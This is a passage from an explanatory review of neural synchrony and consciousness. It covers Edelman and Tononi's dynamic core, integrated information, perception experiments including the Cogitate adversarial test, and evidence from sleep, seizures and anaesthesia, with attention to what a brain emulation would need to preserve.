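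Wide bins are also insensitive to short, fixed lags between neurons. Suppose that a neuron's shared spikes always arrive a fixed time after its partner's. The chance that both spikes land in the same 100 ms bin is 98 per cent for a lag of 2 ms and 87.5 per cent for a lag of 12.5 ms, so the correlation falls to 0.78 and 0.70 respectively. A cell like C, which needs its inputs within 5 ms of each other, would respond reliably to the first pair and only by chance to the second, but the measures would hardly distinguish the two pairs.

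The measures also don't identify the source of the correlations. A common input could produce every coincidence among the four neurons even if none of them were connected, and the cluster index would still be 82. Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis is about neurons that interact, and a high score in a recording is only indirect evidence of interaction.

### How long integration takes and how precise it must be

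The 1998 criterion limits how long groups of neurons may take to become integrated, but does not specify how precisely the signals that integrate them must be timed. These two timescales can differ by a factor of 40 or more.

Suppose that two brain areas exchange signals through cells like C, and that each round trip takes 25 ms. The areas could complete eight round trips in 200 ms and easily meet the criterion, but every exchange would fail if the spikes slipped by 10 ms. In another brain, the cells joining the same two areas might add up their input over 50 ms. That brain could also integrate the areas in 200 ms, and a slip of 10 ms would make little difference. Both brains could have a dynamic core under the hypothesis, and only experiments can show which one is more like the human cortex.

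An emulation therefore needs enough timing precision to reproduce the integration. The requirement in Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis applies to groups of neurons, so a model with one variable per group could in principle meet it. A model with one variable per cortical area probably could not, because its repertoire of states would be too small.

The timescale also makes a core hard to measure. To estimate covariances among n units, a researcher needs more than n time bins, because with n or fewer the determinant of the covariance matrix is zero and its logarithm is undefined. For 1,000 neurons in 100 ms bins, that takes more than 100 seconds of recording. If the core reorganises itself within a second, it will change many times during the recording, and the estimate will be an average over many different cores unless the researcher can repeat the same event many times and measure across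 repetitions.

### What Edelman said later

Edelman gave synchrony a larger role in his later writing. He restated his theory in *Naturalizing consciousness* (2003), and Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes him as holding that reentry selectively favours "synchronously active circuits across widely distributed brain areas". He thought this solved the binding problem, because separate areas could correlate their activity without a controller or master map.

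Edelman wrote *Biology of consciousness* (2011) with Joseph Gally and the psychologist Bernard Baars, whose global workspace theory holds that conscious contents are those the brain broadcasts widely to its many unconscious processes. The paper describes a broadcast as a momentary "snapshot" of the dynamic core. It argues that reentry can produce "synchronous time-locked patterns" that are essential for connecting the functions of different brain areas. It cites evidence, partly from rivalry experiments in which each eye sees an image flickering at its own frequency, that areas contributing to conscious contents show stronger gamma synchrony, possibly locked to a slower rhythm.

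They also suggest that signals may spread through the core itself in integration intervals at about 10 Hz, and that the core may switch periodically from one population of neuronal groups to another. Each interval would last about 100 ms, at the short end of the 1998 range. Four gamma cycles at 40 Hz would fit in one interval, so on this picture fast synchrony would operate within each interval.

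Edelman and Gally speculate that the rhythm might arise if fibres from a distant area mainly contact local inhibitory neurons, so that firing in one area briefly silences the other. Two areas connected in this way could settle into a joint oscillation. Edelman and Gally also propose that the conduction speeds of fibres between the cortex and the thalamus may adapt so that even distant areas can be synchronous.

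Synchrony can also be excessive. Edelman and Gally report an argument that the anaesthetic propofol causes unconsciousness by imposing slow synchrony so widely that brain areas can no longer do different things. This follows from the 1998 hypothesis, which requires differentiation as well as integration. The core hypothesis therefore differs from a simple synchrony theory, because it allows more synchrony to mean less consciousness.

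*Lateral Information Processing by Spiking Neurons* argues that Edelman's dynamic core can't account for gamma synchrony in the EEG, which it calls the best marker of consciousness, or for internally generated states such as daydreaming. It proposes instead that neurons carry consciousness in zones of synchrony that move through gap junctions, sideways connections that pass current directly from cell to cell. The objection about gamma synchrony seems weaker against later statements of Edelman's theory, since he and his colleagues expect reentry to generate such rhythms. The alternative would demand more of an emulation, because gap junctions transmit voltage changes too small to cause a spike, which would be missing from an emulation whose neurons exchange only spikes.

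Edelman's group had built reentry into robots such as Darwin VIII, and in 2011 he and his co-authors thought there was enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artifact. They didn't state how precisely it would have to time its signals.

### Why no single measure is enough

Edelman also had doubts about the measures. In *Theories and measures of consciousness* (Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2006), he and his co-authors examined neural complexity, Tononi's later measure of integrated information, and their own measure, causal density. They concluded that no single measure captures the complexity of the neural systems underlying consciousness and that all three have practical limits.

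The number of subsets is one such limit for neural complexity. A system of 40 units can be split in two in about 550 billion ways. A common shortcut only compares each unit with the rest, which takes 40 comparisons. In the example of two pairs, the shortcut gives 1.02 nats and the full measure gives 1.19.

Causal density depends on the order of events as well as their correlation. Researchers count one unit as influencing another if the first unit's past improves a prediction of the second unit's future, beyond what the second unit's own past provides. Causal density is the number α of statistically significant influences divided by the number of possible ones:

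$$cd=\frac{\alpha}{n(n-1)}$$

Four units have 12 possible influences on one another. If each unit influenced only its partner, α would be 4 and the density a third. The density counts weak and strong influences equally. Seth and colleagues also define a version weighted by strength, but a few strong links can dominate it.

Causal density is more sensitive to timing than the other measures discussed so far. If one neuron affects another after 10 ms, 100 ms bins will usually put the cause and effect in the same bin and lose their order. A researcher who scored an emulation with neural complexity in wide bins might therefore find nothing wrong, even if scoring it with causal density in 5 ms bins would show that most of the influences between neurons had disappeared.

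All three measures depend on the variables and units of measurement chosen to describe the system. Seth and colleagues consider this tolerable for neural complexity and causal density, which nobody has proposed as the amount of experience a system has. According to Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*, their co-author George Reeke thought that researchers should study development and learning as well as static properties of networks. In 2011 Edelman and his colleagues repeated that no measure of integration can by itself explain conscious experience. Such measures leave unexplained, among other things, why experiences are about something and how attention changes them.

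### Integrated information and its time grain

Tononi, by contrast, made a measure the centre of his theory. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* traces integrated information theory to the dynamic core hypothesis. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) proposed that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, and that a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this capacity.

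To calculate Φ, a theorist splits a system into two parts, replaces one part's outputs with random noise, and works out how much the other part's responses vary as a result. The theorist then does the same in the opposite direction and adds the two values. Φ is the sum for the split across which the parts affect each other least, after adjusting for their sizes. Because the method uses interventions, it avoids the problem of common input. For the four unconnected neurons above, Φ would be zero despite their correlations, because noise in one pair would not affect the other.

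Researchers using Edelman and Tononi's earlier measures had to choose the width of the time bins themselves. In Tononi's theory, the right scale in space and time is the one at which Φ is highest. If Φ for a brain peaked at 1 ms, fine timing would be essential under the theory, and a rate-coded emulation would lack the elements that matter. If it peaked at 100 ms, the timing of spikes within each bin would matter only through its effects on later bins.

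Seth and colleagues tried to show that this rule can't work in practice. They describe a network of n neurons in which every neuron receives the same weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs. The last neuron's weight is larger than all the others combined, so the network follows that neuron and settles within two steps, with its neurons either all positive or all negative. If its variables are the neurons' total inputs, Φ equals n bits, so it grows without limit as the network grows. If the variables are instead the neurons' outputs, which are only +1 or −1, the network behaves identically but Φ is at most 2 bits. Choosing between these descriptions is much like choosing whether to describe a neuron by its voltage or by its spikes.

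Their other example is two oscillators so strongly coupled that they stay exactly in phase. Φ is then twice the entropy of the phase, which increases as a researcher divides the cycle more finely. For a 25 ms cycle, steps of 5 ms give 4.6 bits, steps of 1 ms give 9.3 bits and steps of 0.1 ms give 15.9 bits. There is no finest division, so Φ is infinite, and two perfectly synchronous oscillators would have unlimited consciousness. The rule of choosing the scale with the highest Φ therefore gives no answer.

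These proofs apply to Φ as Tononi defined it in 2004. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) rebuilt the theory and redefined integrated information, so the proofs don't automatically carry over. They kept the idea of a definite scale, making it an axiom that each experience has unique borders and a particular "spatio-temporal grain". They also set out how physical mechanisms, such as neurons or logic gates, must be arranged to produce experience. In a computer emulation, those mechanisms would be the computer's own gates, so the relevant time grain would be the hardware's, however precisely the software timed its simulated spikes.

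## Perception experiments: does synchrony follow what people see?

If synchrony joins features into objects, or holds a dynamic core together, it should change when a person's experience changes, even if the image stays the same. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for such changes in cats, monkeys and people. The subjects are awake throughout, so these experiments provide evidence about the content of consciousness. Sleep, anaesthesia and seizures provide better evidence about its level.

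### How to separate seeing from stimulation

The most common design compares trials on which people report seeing an image with trials on which they miss it. Experimenters either make the image so faint or noisy that people detect it about half the time, or quickly follow it with a second image, called a mask, that keeps it out of awareness. Seen and missed trials are physically identical when the image is faint, but often differ when it is masked. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human brain, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) point out that the mask's timing or duration can differ between seen and missed trials, which may itself change the brain's response.

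In binocular rivalry experiments, researchers show each eye a different image. If the images differ too much to fuse, people see one and then the other, although nothing on the screen changes. Researchers can then compare the brain's response to an image when the person sees it and when it is suppressed. Some also make each image flicker at its own frequency, a technique called frequency tagging. Neurons that respond to an image rise and fall in activity at its flicker rate, so researchers can tell which image they are responding to.

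Most of these experiments rely on people to report what they see, usually by pressing a button. Deciding, remembering and moving a finger also change brain activity, so a signal that separates seen from unseen trials may only be a consequence of the experience. No-report designs try to avoid this. Some infer what a person sees from involuntary eye movements. Others use inattentional blindness, in which people concentrate on a task at the centre of the screen and don't notice the shapes around it until the experimenter mentions them. Stockart and colleagues warn that people who don't have to report anything may still think about what they see, or may pay less attention and miss more of what is shown.

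Other experiments show images that nobody could miss and vary how long they stay on the screen. Because people see the image on every trial, these experiments can't establish whether a signal reflects conscious perception or unconscious processing. They can provide evidence against a theory that requires a particular signal for consciousness, if that signal is missing while people see the image and the method could have detected it.

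### Synchrony that followed perception

The result most favourable to synchrony comes from a 1997 study by Pascal Fries, Singer and their colleagues. They studied cats with a squint, whose brains tend to suppress the input from one eye, and showed each eye a different pattern. In the primary visual cortex, neurons responding to the pattern the cat perceived became more synchronous in the gamma band, and those responding to the suppressed pattern became less so. Their firing rates did not change correspondingly. Gallotto and colleagues count the experiment among the main evidence that gamma synchrony reflects which of two images an animal sees. If the same were true throughout the brain, a rate-coded emulation would lack whatever distinguished the perceived pattern from the suppressed one.

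In people, the early evidence came mainly from EEG. Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues (1999) showed people black-and-white pictures that look like faces when upright and like meaningless shapes when upside down. Gamma synchrony between distant electrodes appeared when people saw a face. Lucia Melloni, Singer and their colleagues (2007) showed people words along with masks that could hide them. Gamma power at individual electrodes rose by a similar amount whether or not people saw the word, but only seen words produced a brief burst of gamma synchrony between distant sites, within and across hemispheres.

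The effect also appears in touch and in frequency bands other than gamma. Gallotto and colleagues describe an experiment in which a touch on one hand increased gamma synchrony in the part of the cortex that handles touch, but only if the person felt it. Stockart and colleagues describe a study of ten patients with electrodes inside the brain, in which seen words increased synchrony across the cortex in the beta band, just below gamma. They add that neither this study nor a later one that found stronger coupling within the prefrontal cortex used a no-report design, so both may have measured the effects of preparing a report.

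In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) linked synchrony to the moment when perception switches. They recorded EEG from nine people during binocular rivalry. Power at 35 to 45 Hz peaked twice before each button press that reported a switch, at 600 to 540 ms and again at 280 to 220 ms. The researchers traced both bursts to the prefrontal and parietal cortex, among other regions, and report that synchrony within and between these regions followed a slower theta rhythm. They propose that a gamma-synchronous network forms and dissolves once per theta cycle, and that each cycle can hold one discrete experience. Lawrence Ward, a co-author, later placed experience in the thalamus.

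This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the two windows partly because gamma peaked there and used the trough as their baseline, so this selection produced some of the difference in power. The midpoints of the windows are 320 ms apart, which corresponds to about 3 Hz, below the paper's theta range of 4 to 7 Hz. Participants pressed the button with their right hand, and the left motor cortex, which controls that hand, was significantly active only in the later window, so at least part of the later burst reflected the report.

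In the late 1990s Tononi, Ramesh Srinivasan, Edelman and their colleagues applied frequency tagging to rivalry, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. When people perceived the flickering image, signals at its flicker frequency became stronger and more synchronous between distant sites. Doesburg and colleagues describe related work that located the sources of the signals and found that synchrony between regions peaked while the tagged image was dominant and fell sharply when it was suppressed.

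Frequency tagging makes it easy to identify which image a signal belongs to, but, as Doesburg and colleagues acknowledge, the experimenter supplies the rhythm. The results therefore do not show which rhythms, if any, the brain would use by itself. Two areas that both follow a flickering light more closely when a person sees it will also become more synchronous with each other, whether or not they are exchanging signals.

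### Gamma that followed the evidence or the task

Other experiments separated the strength of the stimulus from whether people see it, though the two usually vary together. Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, used photographs of faces with varying amounts of noise mixed into their spatial structure. He measured how each person's detection rate depended on the noise. He then chose three noise levels at which that person should detect a face 0.5, 50 and 99.5 per cent of the time, and recorded MEG during 400 trials.

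Perry tested 25 people and excluded three who saw too few of the threshold faces. In the other 22, he found a face-responsive site on the underside of the left hemisphere in 20 people and on the underside of the right hemisphere in 17. Gamma amplitude at these sites did not differ significantly between threshold faces that people saw and those they missed, but it rose with the amount of evidence in the image. Clear faces produced more gamma than threshold faces that people also saw, and threshold faces that people missed produced more than the noisiest images, in which they also saw no face.

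This null result is stronger evidence for the left hemisphere than for the right. Perry measured gamma as a percentage change from its level before the image appeared. On the left, extra evidence raised gamma by about 2.5 percentage points, and the confidence interval for seen minus unseen trials ran from −1.6 to 1.3, so an equally large effect of awareness is unlikely. On the right, the two effects of evidence were about 1.8 and 2.8 points, and the interval ran from −1.4 to 3.1, so awareness could have had as large an effect without the experiment detecting it.

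Jaan Aru, Melloni, Singer and their colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 using electrodes on the surface of six patients' brains. They made faint pictures easier to see in two ways, by improving the picture or by showing the patient a clear version beforehand. Patients reported seeing more pictures in both cases. According to Stockart and colleagues, six of the seven sites that preferred a particular category of picture responded more strongly to better pictures, but none responded more strongly after a preview. If gamma activity at these sites had determined what the patients saw, the preview should have raised it too. Stockart and colleagues also mention that the preview may have changed what patients were willing to report rather than what they saw.

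Michael Pitts and colleagues (2014) ran an inattentional blindness experiment in which people first viewed shapes without noticing them, then noticed them while doing another task, and finally used them in the task. Perry cites the study as evidence that gamma amplitude may depend on whether a stimulus matters to the task. If so, a person could see a shape clearly without any increase in gamma.

Some recordings point the other way. In five patients, activity above the usual gamma range in the fusiform gyrus, a region that responds strongly to faces, matched ratings of how visible a face was better than it matched the strength of the image. Stockart and colleagues also trained a classifier on recordings from 29 patients to distinguish seen from unseen faces when the patients reported immediately. In a no-report version of the task, the same classifier could distinguish stronger faces from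 weaker ones using activity in the ventral visual cortex, where the fusiform gyrus lies, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex. The visual signal evidently doesn't depend on preparing a report. But the no-report task compared stronger with weaker faces, which brings back the difficulty that Perry and Aru were trying to remove.

All these studies measured the amplitude of gamma at single sites. Melloni and colleagues had also found no difference in local amplitude between seen and unseen words, but they did find a difference in synchrony between distant sites. The results of Perry, Aru and Pitts are therefore strong evidence against the idea that awareness of an object consists of a burst of gamma in the area that represents it, but much weaker evidence against Singer's later proposal, which concerns synchrony across widely separated areas.

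### Two kinds of gamma, and a signal from the eyes

Researchers use "gamma" for two different signals. One is a narrowband rhythm, an oscillation with a peak at a particular frequency, such as 40 or 50 Hz. The other is broadband high gamma, a rise in power across a wide range, often 70 to 150 Hz, with no particular rhythm. Stockart and colleagues describe high gamma as a sign of how much the neurons near an electrode are firing, although it may partly reflect activity in dendrites. An increase in high gamma can mean that nearby neurons are firing more, even if at unrelated times.

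The fusiform gyrus recordings, the classifier study and the study by Aru and colleagues all used high gamma. Their results are best read as evidence about firing rates, which a rate-coded emulation preserves. Only narrowband gamma corresponds to the rhythm that Crick and Koch had in mind.

That rhythm depends heavily on the image. In 2015 Dora Hermes and colleagues reported that, in recordings from the surface of the human visual cortex, striped patterns called gratings produced strong narrowband gamma. Many other images, including photographs of natural scenes, produced little or none, though all of them raised broadband power. People have no trouble seeing photographs, so a strong gamma rhythm in the early visual cortex can't be necessary for seeing. The dependence on the image also makes the cat experiments harder to generalise, because bars and gratings are the stimuli most likely to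 produce the rhythm.

Eye movements can also contaminate scalp recordings. Even when people try to keep their eyes still, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades, and each jump produces a brief electrical pulse from the eye muscles. Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues found in 2008 that these pulses account for much of the gamma that scalp EEG picks up between about 200 and 300 ms after an image appears. The frequency of microsaccades depends on what people are looking at and attending to, so the artefact can differ between conditions just as a brain response would.

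A single pulse from the eyes also reaches many electrodes at once, which could be mistaken for synchrony between distant brain areas. The EEG studies by Rodriguez, Melloni and Doesburg were published before the finding or soon after it. Their results may still be right, but they need support from recordings that pick up less from the eyes, such as those made inside the skull.

### The Cogitate test

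In the largest test of this kind, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers to design one experiment. They registered in advance the design, each theory's predictions and what would count as failure. The neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

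The theories were integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, a version of Baars's global workspace theory. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. Its supporters predicted that for as long as a person consciously sees an image, areas that respond to its category, such as faces, would stay synchronised in the gamma band with V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex. Workspace theorists predicted a brief period of synchrony between the category areas and the prefrontal cortex, 300 to 500 ms after the image appears.

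The consortium tested 256 people on the same task: 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, 102 with MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes already in place inside the skull. They saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw one of a few target images. In half the trials, the image belonged to a category that didn't matter to the task, and the consortium focused on these trials so that reporting would interfere less. For MEG and fMRI, it used a third of the data to settle the analysis and based its published results on the rest, which included MEG data from 65 people.

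#### Measuring synchrony across trials

The registered measure was pairwise phase consistency. On each of N trials, researchers record the phase difference θ between two sites at a given frequency f and time t. They then compare every pair of trials:

$$\mathrm{PPC}(f,t)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\sum_{k=j+1}^{N}\cos\big(\theta_j(f,t)-\theta_k(f,t)\big)$$

If the phase difference is the same on every trial, every cosine is 1, so PPC is 1. If the phase differences are random, the cosines average to zero. PPC equals (NR² − 1)/(N − 1), where R is the vector strength described earlier, computed from the phase differences of N trials instead of from spikes. Small samples bias R but not PPC. With 50 trials of random phase differences, R would average about 0.13 and PPC would average zero.

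The measure requires the same lag on every trial, which is a much harder test at high frequencies. Suppose that two areas are perfectly synchronised on each trial, but that the lag between them varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5 ms. If the variation follows a bell curve, the expected value of the measure is

$$\mathrm{PPC}=e^{-(2\pi f\sigma)^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation. At 10 Hz this gives 0.91, at 40 Hz it gives 0.21, and at 80 Hz it is only 0.002. An experimenter would see strong synchrony at low frequencies and almost none in the upper gamma band, even though the two areas were perfectly synchronised within every trial.

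#### What the consortium found

The table shows the results for connections between the category areas and the two regions of interest. All of them compare faces with objects.

| Measure | Recording | With V1/V2 | With prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase consistency (registered) | Electrodes inside the skull | Brief, at 2–25 Hz only | None in the predicted window |
| Phase consistency (registered) | MEG | Brief, at 2–25 Hz only, for face areas | Brief, at 2–25 Hz only, for face areas |
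| Shared changes in amplitude (exploratory) | Electrodes inside the skull | Brief and mostly gamma for object areas, scarce for face areas | Gamma, in the predicted window, for both |
| Shared changes in amplitude (exploratory) | MEG | Brief, below 25 Hz, for face areas | Brief, below 25 Hz, for face areas |
| Shared changes in blood flow | fMRI | Present for face areas only | Present for face areas only |

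On the registered measure, the electrodes inside the skull detected synchrony between category areas and V1/V2, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and did not reach the gamma band. Most of it came from the stimulus-evoked response. An image sets off a wave of activity in both areas with nearly the same timing on every trial, so their phases line up across trials even if neither area influences the other.

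The consortium also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit the absence of an effect than its presence. For synchrony with V1/V2, the electrode data gave factors from 1.15, which is practically no evidence, to 4.9. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, these factors would raise the probability of no effect to 53 and 83 per cent respectively. For the prefrontal cortex the factors ranged from 2.62 to 5.32, and for gamma synchrony in MEG they were all above 3, which corresponds to a probability above 75 per cent.

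The main weakness is that only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, because doctors place them to find the source of a patient's seizures. The analysis of amplitude in V1/V2 used only four patients. The consortium nevertheless calls the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and says that its combination of methods gave the prediction the best test so far.

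Phase estimates from signals that pool so many neurons are sensitive to noise, so the consortium added an exploratory measure of whether the amplitudes of two signals rise and fall together, whatever their phases. The result favoured workspace theory, since gamma amplitude in the prefrontal cortex and in both category areas changed together at about the predicted time. Coupling with V1/V2 was again brief. The consortium turned to this measure after the registered one had supported neither theory, so the result needs a new test.

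Even if other laboratories confirm the result, it would add little to what an emulation needs. Amplitudes can change together without any agreement in phase. If broadband activity tracks local firing, the finding may mean only that neurons in two areas increase their firing rates at the same time, which a rate-coded emulation could reproduce.

#### The reply and what it leaves open

Integrated information theory's proponents accept that the experiment didn't confirm their prediction, but they dispute how much it shows. They object to the shortage of electrodes in V1 and V2 and to how the consortium chose sites. The registered plan called for sites whose activity stayed high in all three time windows, but the final analysis included sites that were active in any one of them. This could have brought in areas unrelated to the experience. The consortium reports that restricting the analysis to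 active electrodes gave similar results, but with so few electrodes in V1 and V2, that check is weak evidence.

They also suggest that eye movements may have hidden a lasting effect. Microsaccades seemed to become more frequent after half a second, and each one shifts the image slightly across the retina. Neurons in V1 and V2 have small receptive fields, so a different set would then represent the same face. Synchrony could last as long as the image but move between groups of neurons, so an electrode over the original group would miss it. Denser recordings in animals could test this.

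The proponents' other suggestion, that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they predicted, is less convincing. It fits the effects at 2 to 25 Hz, but those were brief and mostly caused by the image appearing. The central prediction was that synchrony would last as long as the experience, and these effects did not.

The theory's prediction was about any conscious visual experience, and people saw these images clearly. The result therefore counts against the theory even though faces and objects may well produce a weak gamma rhythm in V1 and V2, given what Hermes and colleagues found.

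The results are weaker evidence about the 40 Hz theories. The consortium notes that Melloni and Singer's version of synchrony theory does not predict sustained synchrony in posterior cortex. The analysis also subtracted one visible category from another. If gamma synchrony rises whenever a person sees anything, it would rise equally for faces and objects, and the subtraction would remove it. Melloni and colleagues had found their burst by comparing seen words with unseen ones, but the Cogitate experiment had no unseen images.

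*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) argues from the same results that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, but that the more important problem is what the recordings can detect. Work with animals may help. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Koch and Tononi, set out a plan for testing both theories in non-human primates and mice.

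### What field recordings can't show about spikes

Electrodes inside the skull record from much closer to neurons than EEG or MEG does, but most of them still measure populations. Stockart and colleagues, who reviewed 37 articles published between 2001 and 2025, say a standard clinical electrode records from 3 to 5 mm of cortex. The consortium analysed gamma because it is closely linked to spiking, which integrated information theory treats as part of the physical basis of consciousness. However, it had no single-neuron recordings, so it couldn't check how gamma related to spikes.

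A population can have a strong rhythm while its neurons hardly synchronise with one another. Suppose an electrode picks up 10,000 neurons, each firing at random 5 times a second on average, and a 40 Hz rhythm raises and lowers each neuron's chance of firing by 20 per cent. The population emits an average of 250 spikes in a 5 ms window. The rhythm raises and lowers this count by nearly 50, while random variation has a standard deviation of only 16, so the oscillation would be obvious in the summed activity.

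Any two of these neurons, however, fire within 5 ms of each other about 0.25 times a second by chance, and the rhythm adds only about 1.5 per cent to that, or one extra coincidence every four or five minutes. A mean-field model with a short averaging window could reproduce the rhythm completely. The field recording would not show whether the brain contained this loose arrangement or small groups of neurons that fired together on every cycle, as von der Malsburg's theory requires.

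The reverse can happen too. If 20 of the 10,000 neurons fired together within 3 ms, at moments unrelated to any rhythm, they would barely alter the summed signal. So even a perfect null result at the field level would not test the spike-level requirement.

Stockart and colleagues also argue that, for theories that depend on precise timing, only microelectrodes can confirm that neurons lock their spikes to a particular phase, because these electrodes are fine enough to record individual neurons. They list seven studies that used microelectrodes in people to compare perceived with unperceived stimuli. In one, with 14 people, medial temporal lobe neurons that responded most to a particular picture fired when the person saw it but not when another image suppressed it. In another, with nine people, firing rates began to shift in favour of the upcoming image more than a second before the person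 reported a switch.

These findings differ from the one in cats, where synchrony changed and firing rates did not. The difference may depend on the brain area, since the cat recordings came from the first stage of visual processing in the cortex and the human ones from much later stages. If so, firing rates in later areas carry information about what a person sees, and a rate-coded emulation could preserve it, provided those rates don't depend on synchrony in earlier areas. Fries and colleagues suspected that they do. They thought synchrony in early areas might select which signals influence perception and behaviour, much as the alignment of A and B determined whether C fired.

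## Sleep, anaesthesia and seizures: synchrony without consciousness

Unlike the perception experiments, comparisons of whole-brain states, such as wakefulness and deep sleep, test whether synchrony between distant areas is enough for consciousness. Some of the strongest synchrony that researchers record comes from people who are in deep sleep or having a seizure, which is evidence that it isn't enough.

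### Neurons that fall silent together

People almost always dream in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, but when woken from deep non-REM sleep early in the night, they often report no experience. In this deep sleep, brainstem cells that normally keep the cortex active fire less. Potassium then flows out of cortical neurons more easily, which lowers their voltage and makes it hard for them to keep firing. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) describes how, as a result, large populations of neurons switch together between an "up state", in which they fire, and a "down state", in which they are silent. Each shared down state appears on the scalp as a large slow wave.

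This kind of synchrony needs very little precision in spike timing. Suppose every neuron fires at random 10 times a second in the up state and never in the down state, and that the population spends half its time in each. In 100 ms bins, random firing contributes 0.5 to the variance of a neuron's spike count and the switching contributes 0.25. Any two neurons share only the switching, so their correlation is 0.25/0.75, or a third, even though they fire independently within each state. A rate-coded emulation or a mean-field model could easily reproduce this. Deep sleep is therefore evidence about whether coordinated changes in firing rate are enough for consciousness, but it provides little evidence about groups of neurons that fire within 3 ms of one another, as von der Malsburg's theory requires.

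Large slow waves don't prove that a person is unconscious. The review *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) lists conscious people who had them after taking the drugs atropine or tiagabine, and rare cases of children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder.

### Seizures that synchronise the thalamus and cortex

In an absence seizure, a person, usually a child, stops what they are doing, stares for several seconds and then carries on. The EEG shows about three "spike-and-wave" cycles a second across both hemispheres. The "spike" here is a sharp peak in the EEG from many neurons firing together, and the wave reflects their shared silence. *Brain mechanisms of altered conscious states during epileptic seizures* attributes the complete loss of consciousness in absence seizures and convulsive tonic–clonic seizures to epileptic activity in both the cortex and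 the structures beneath it.

Temporal-lobe seizures are more informative, because some abolish awareness and others leave it intact. Arthuis, Valton and colleagues (2009), in *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 12 patients being assessed for surgery. They measured synchrony by how well a fitted curve could predict the signal at one site from the signal at another. When patients lost consciousness, synchrony rose between distant regions, including the thalamus and the parietal cortex. The more severe the loss, the stronger the synchrony between thalamus and cortex. Arthuis and colleagues suggest that excessive synchrony overloads these regions, so that they can't process incoming information. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Llinás's theory, because the structures he thought produced experience by synchronising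 became more synchronous as experience apparently disappeared.

El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*, used permutation entropy to measure how regular each signal became in 36 temporal-lobe seizures from 16 patients. Permutation entropy is based on the order of successive values in a recording. Three successive values, for example, can come in six orders, such as rising throughout or peaking in the middle. Entropy is high when all six orders occur about equally often, as in an irregular signal, and low when the values mostly rise throughout or fall throughout, as in a smooth, slow rhythm.

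Entropy fell across both hemispheres in the 20 seizures that profoundly impaired consciousness, but it fell little, and mainly in the temporal lobes, in the nine that left consciousness intact. A single cutoff separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers chose it using the same seizures, so it needs testing on others.

Synchrony may not cause the loss of consciousness in these patients. According to the network inhibition hypothesis, the seizure disrupts arousal systems beneath the cortex, which puts the cortex into a state like deep sleep. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* supports this account with evidence that patients who lose consciousness have fast seizure activity in the temporal lobe but oscillations of only 1 to 2 Hz in the frontal and parietal cortex. Some of the synchrony that Arthuis and colleagues measured could come from these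 shared slow waves. However, El Youssef and colleagues also cite work linking changes in consciousness to excessive synchrony in the beta and gamma bands, which slow waves wouldn't explain.

The argument against sufficiency requires only that synchrony was present and consciousness absent, whichever account is right. The absence of consciousness is less certain than the presence of synchrony, because examiners judge consciousness during a seizure largely by whether the patient responds. A seizure that disrupts language and memory could leave a patient with experiences they can't report at the time or recall later.

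### Gamma under anaesthesia

Slow waves and absence seizures are far slower than Crick and Koch's 40 Hz rhythm. Anaesthesia provides a closer test because some gamma activity survives it. The effect on gamma power depends on the drug and the frequency. *Attenuation of High-Frequency (50-200 Hz) Thalamocortical EEG Rhythms by Propofol in Rats* cites evidence that propofol and isoflurane weaken cortical rhythms above 50 Hz in people and animals. *Reduction in cortical gamma synchrony during depolarized state of slow wave activity* reports that in mice given ketamine and the sedative xylazine, gamma power rose at first, then settled near or below its waking level while the anaesthesia was stable.

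The gamma in these mice occurred during the up state of each slow wave. Its phase synchrony between areas was lower than in waking mice, and the difference was significant between areas involved in touch and movement. This fits Singer's later proposal that consciousness accompanies synchrony across widely separated areas, while local rhythms can continue without consciousness.

Other forms of coordination increase under anaesthesia. Pal, Silverstein and colleagues (2017), in *Propofol, Sevoflurane, and Ketamine Induce a Reversible Increase in Delta-Gamma and Theta-Gamma*, found that all three drugs made the strength of gamma in rats' frontal cortex depend more on the phase of slower rhythms. Doesburg and colleagues had proposed that discrete conscious moments are based on a similar arrangement, in which a gamma network forms once in every theta cycle. If the rats were unconscious, that arrangement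 can't be sufficient for consciousness.

It is harder to say whether people were unconscious under ketamine than under propofol or xenon. Sarasso and colleagues gave 18 volunteers one of the three drugs, six on each, until they stopped responding. Power at 30 to 40 Hz fell under xenon and rose under ketamine. All six people given ketamine later described long, vivid dreams, so the rise may not be an example of gamma without consciousness. Nobody given propofol reported any experience, and one person given xenon had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking.

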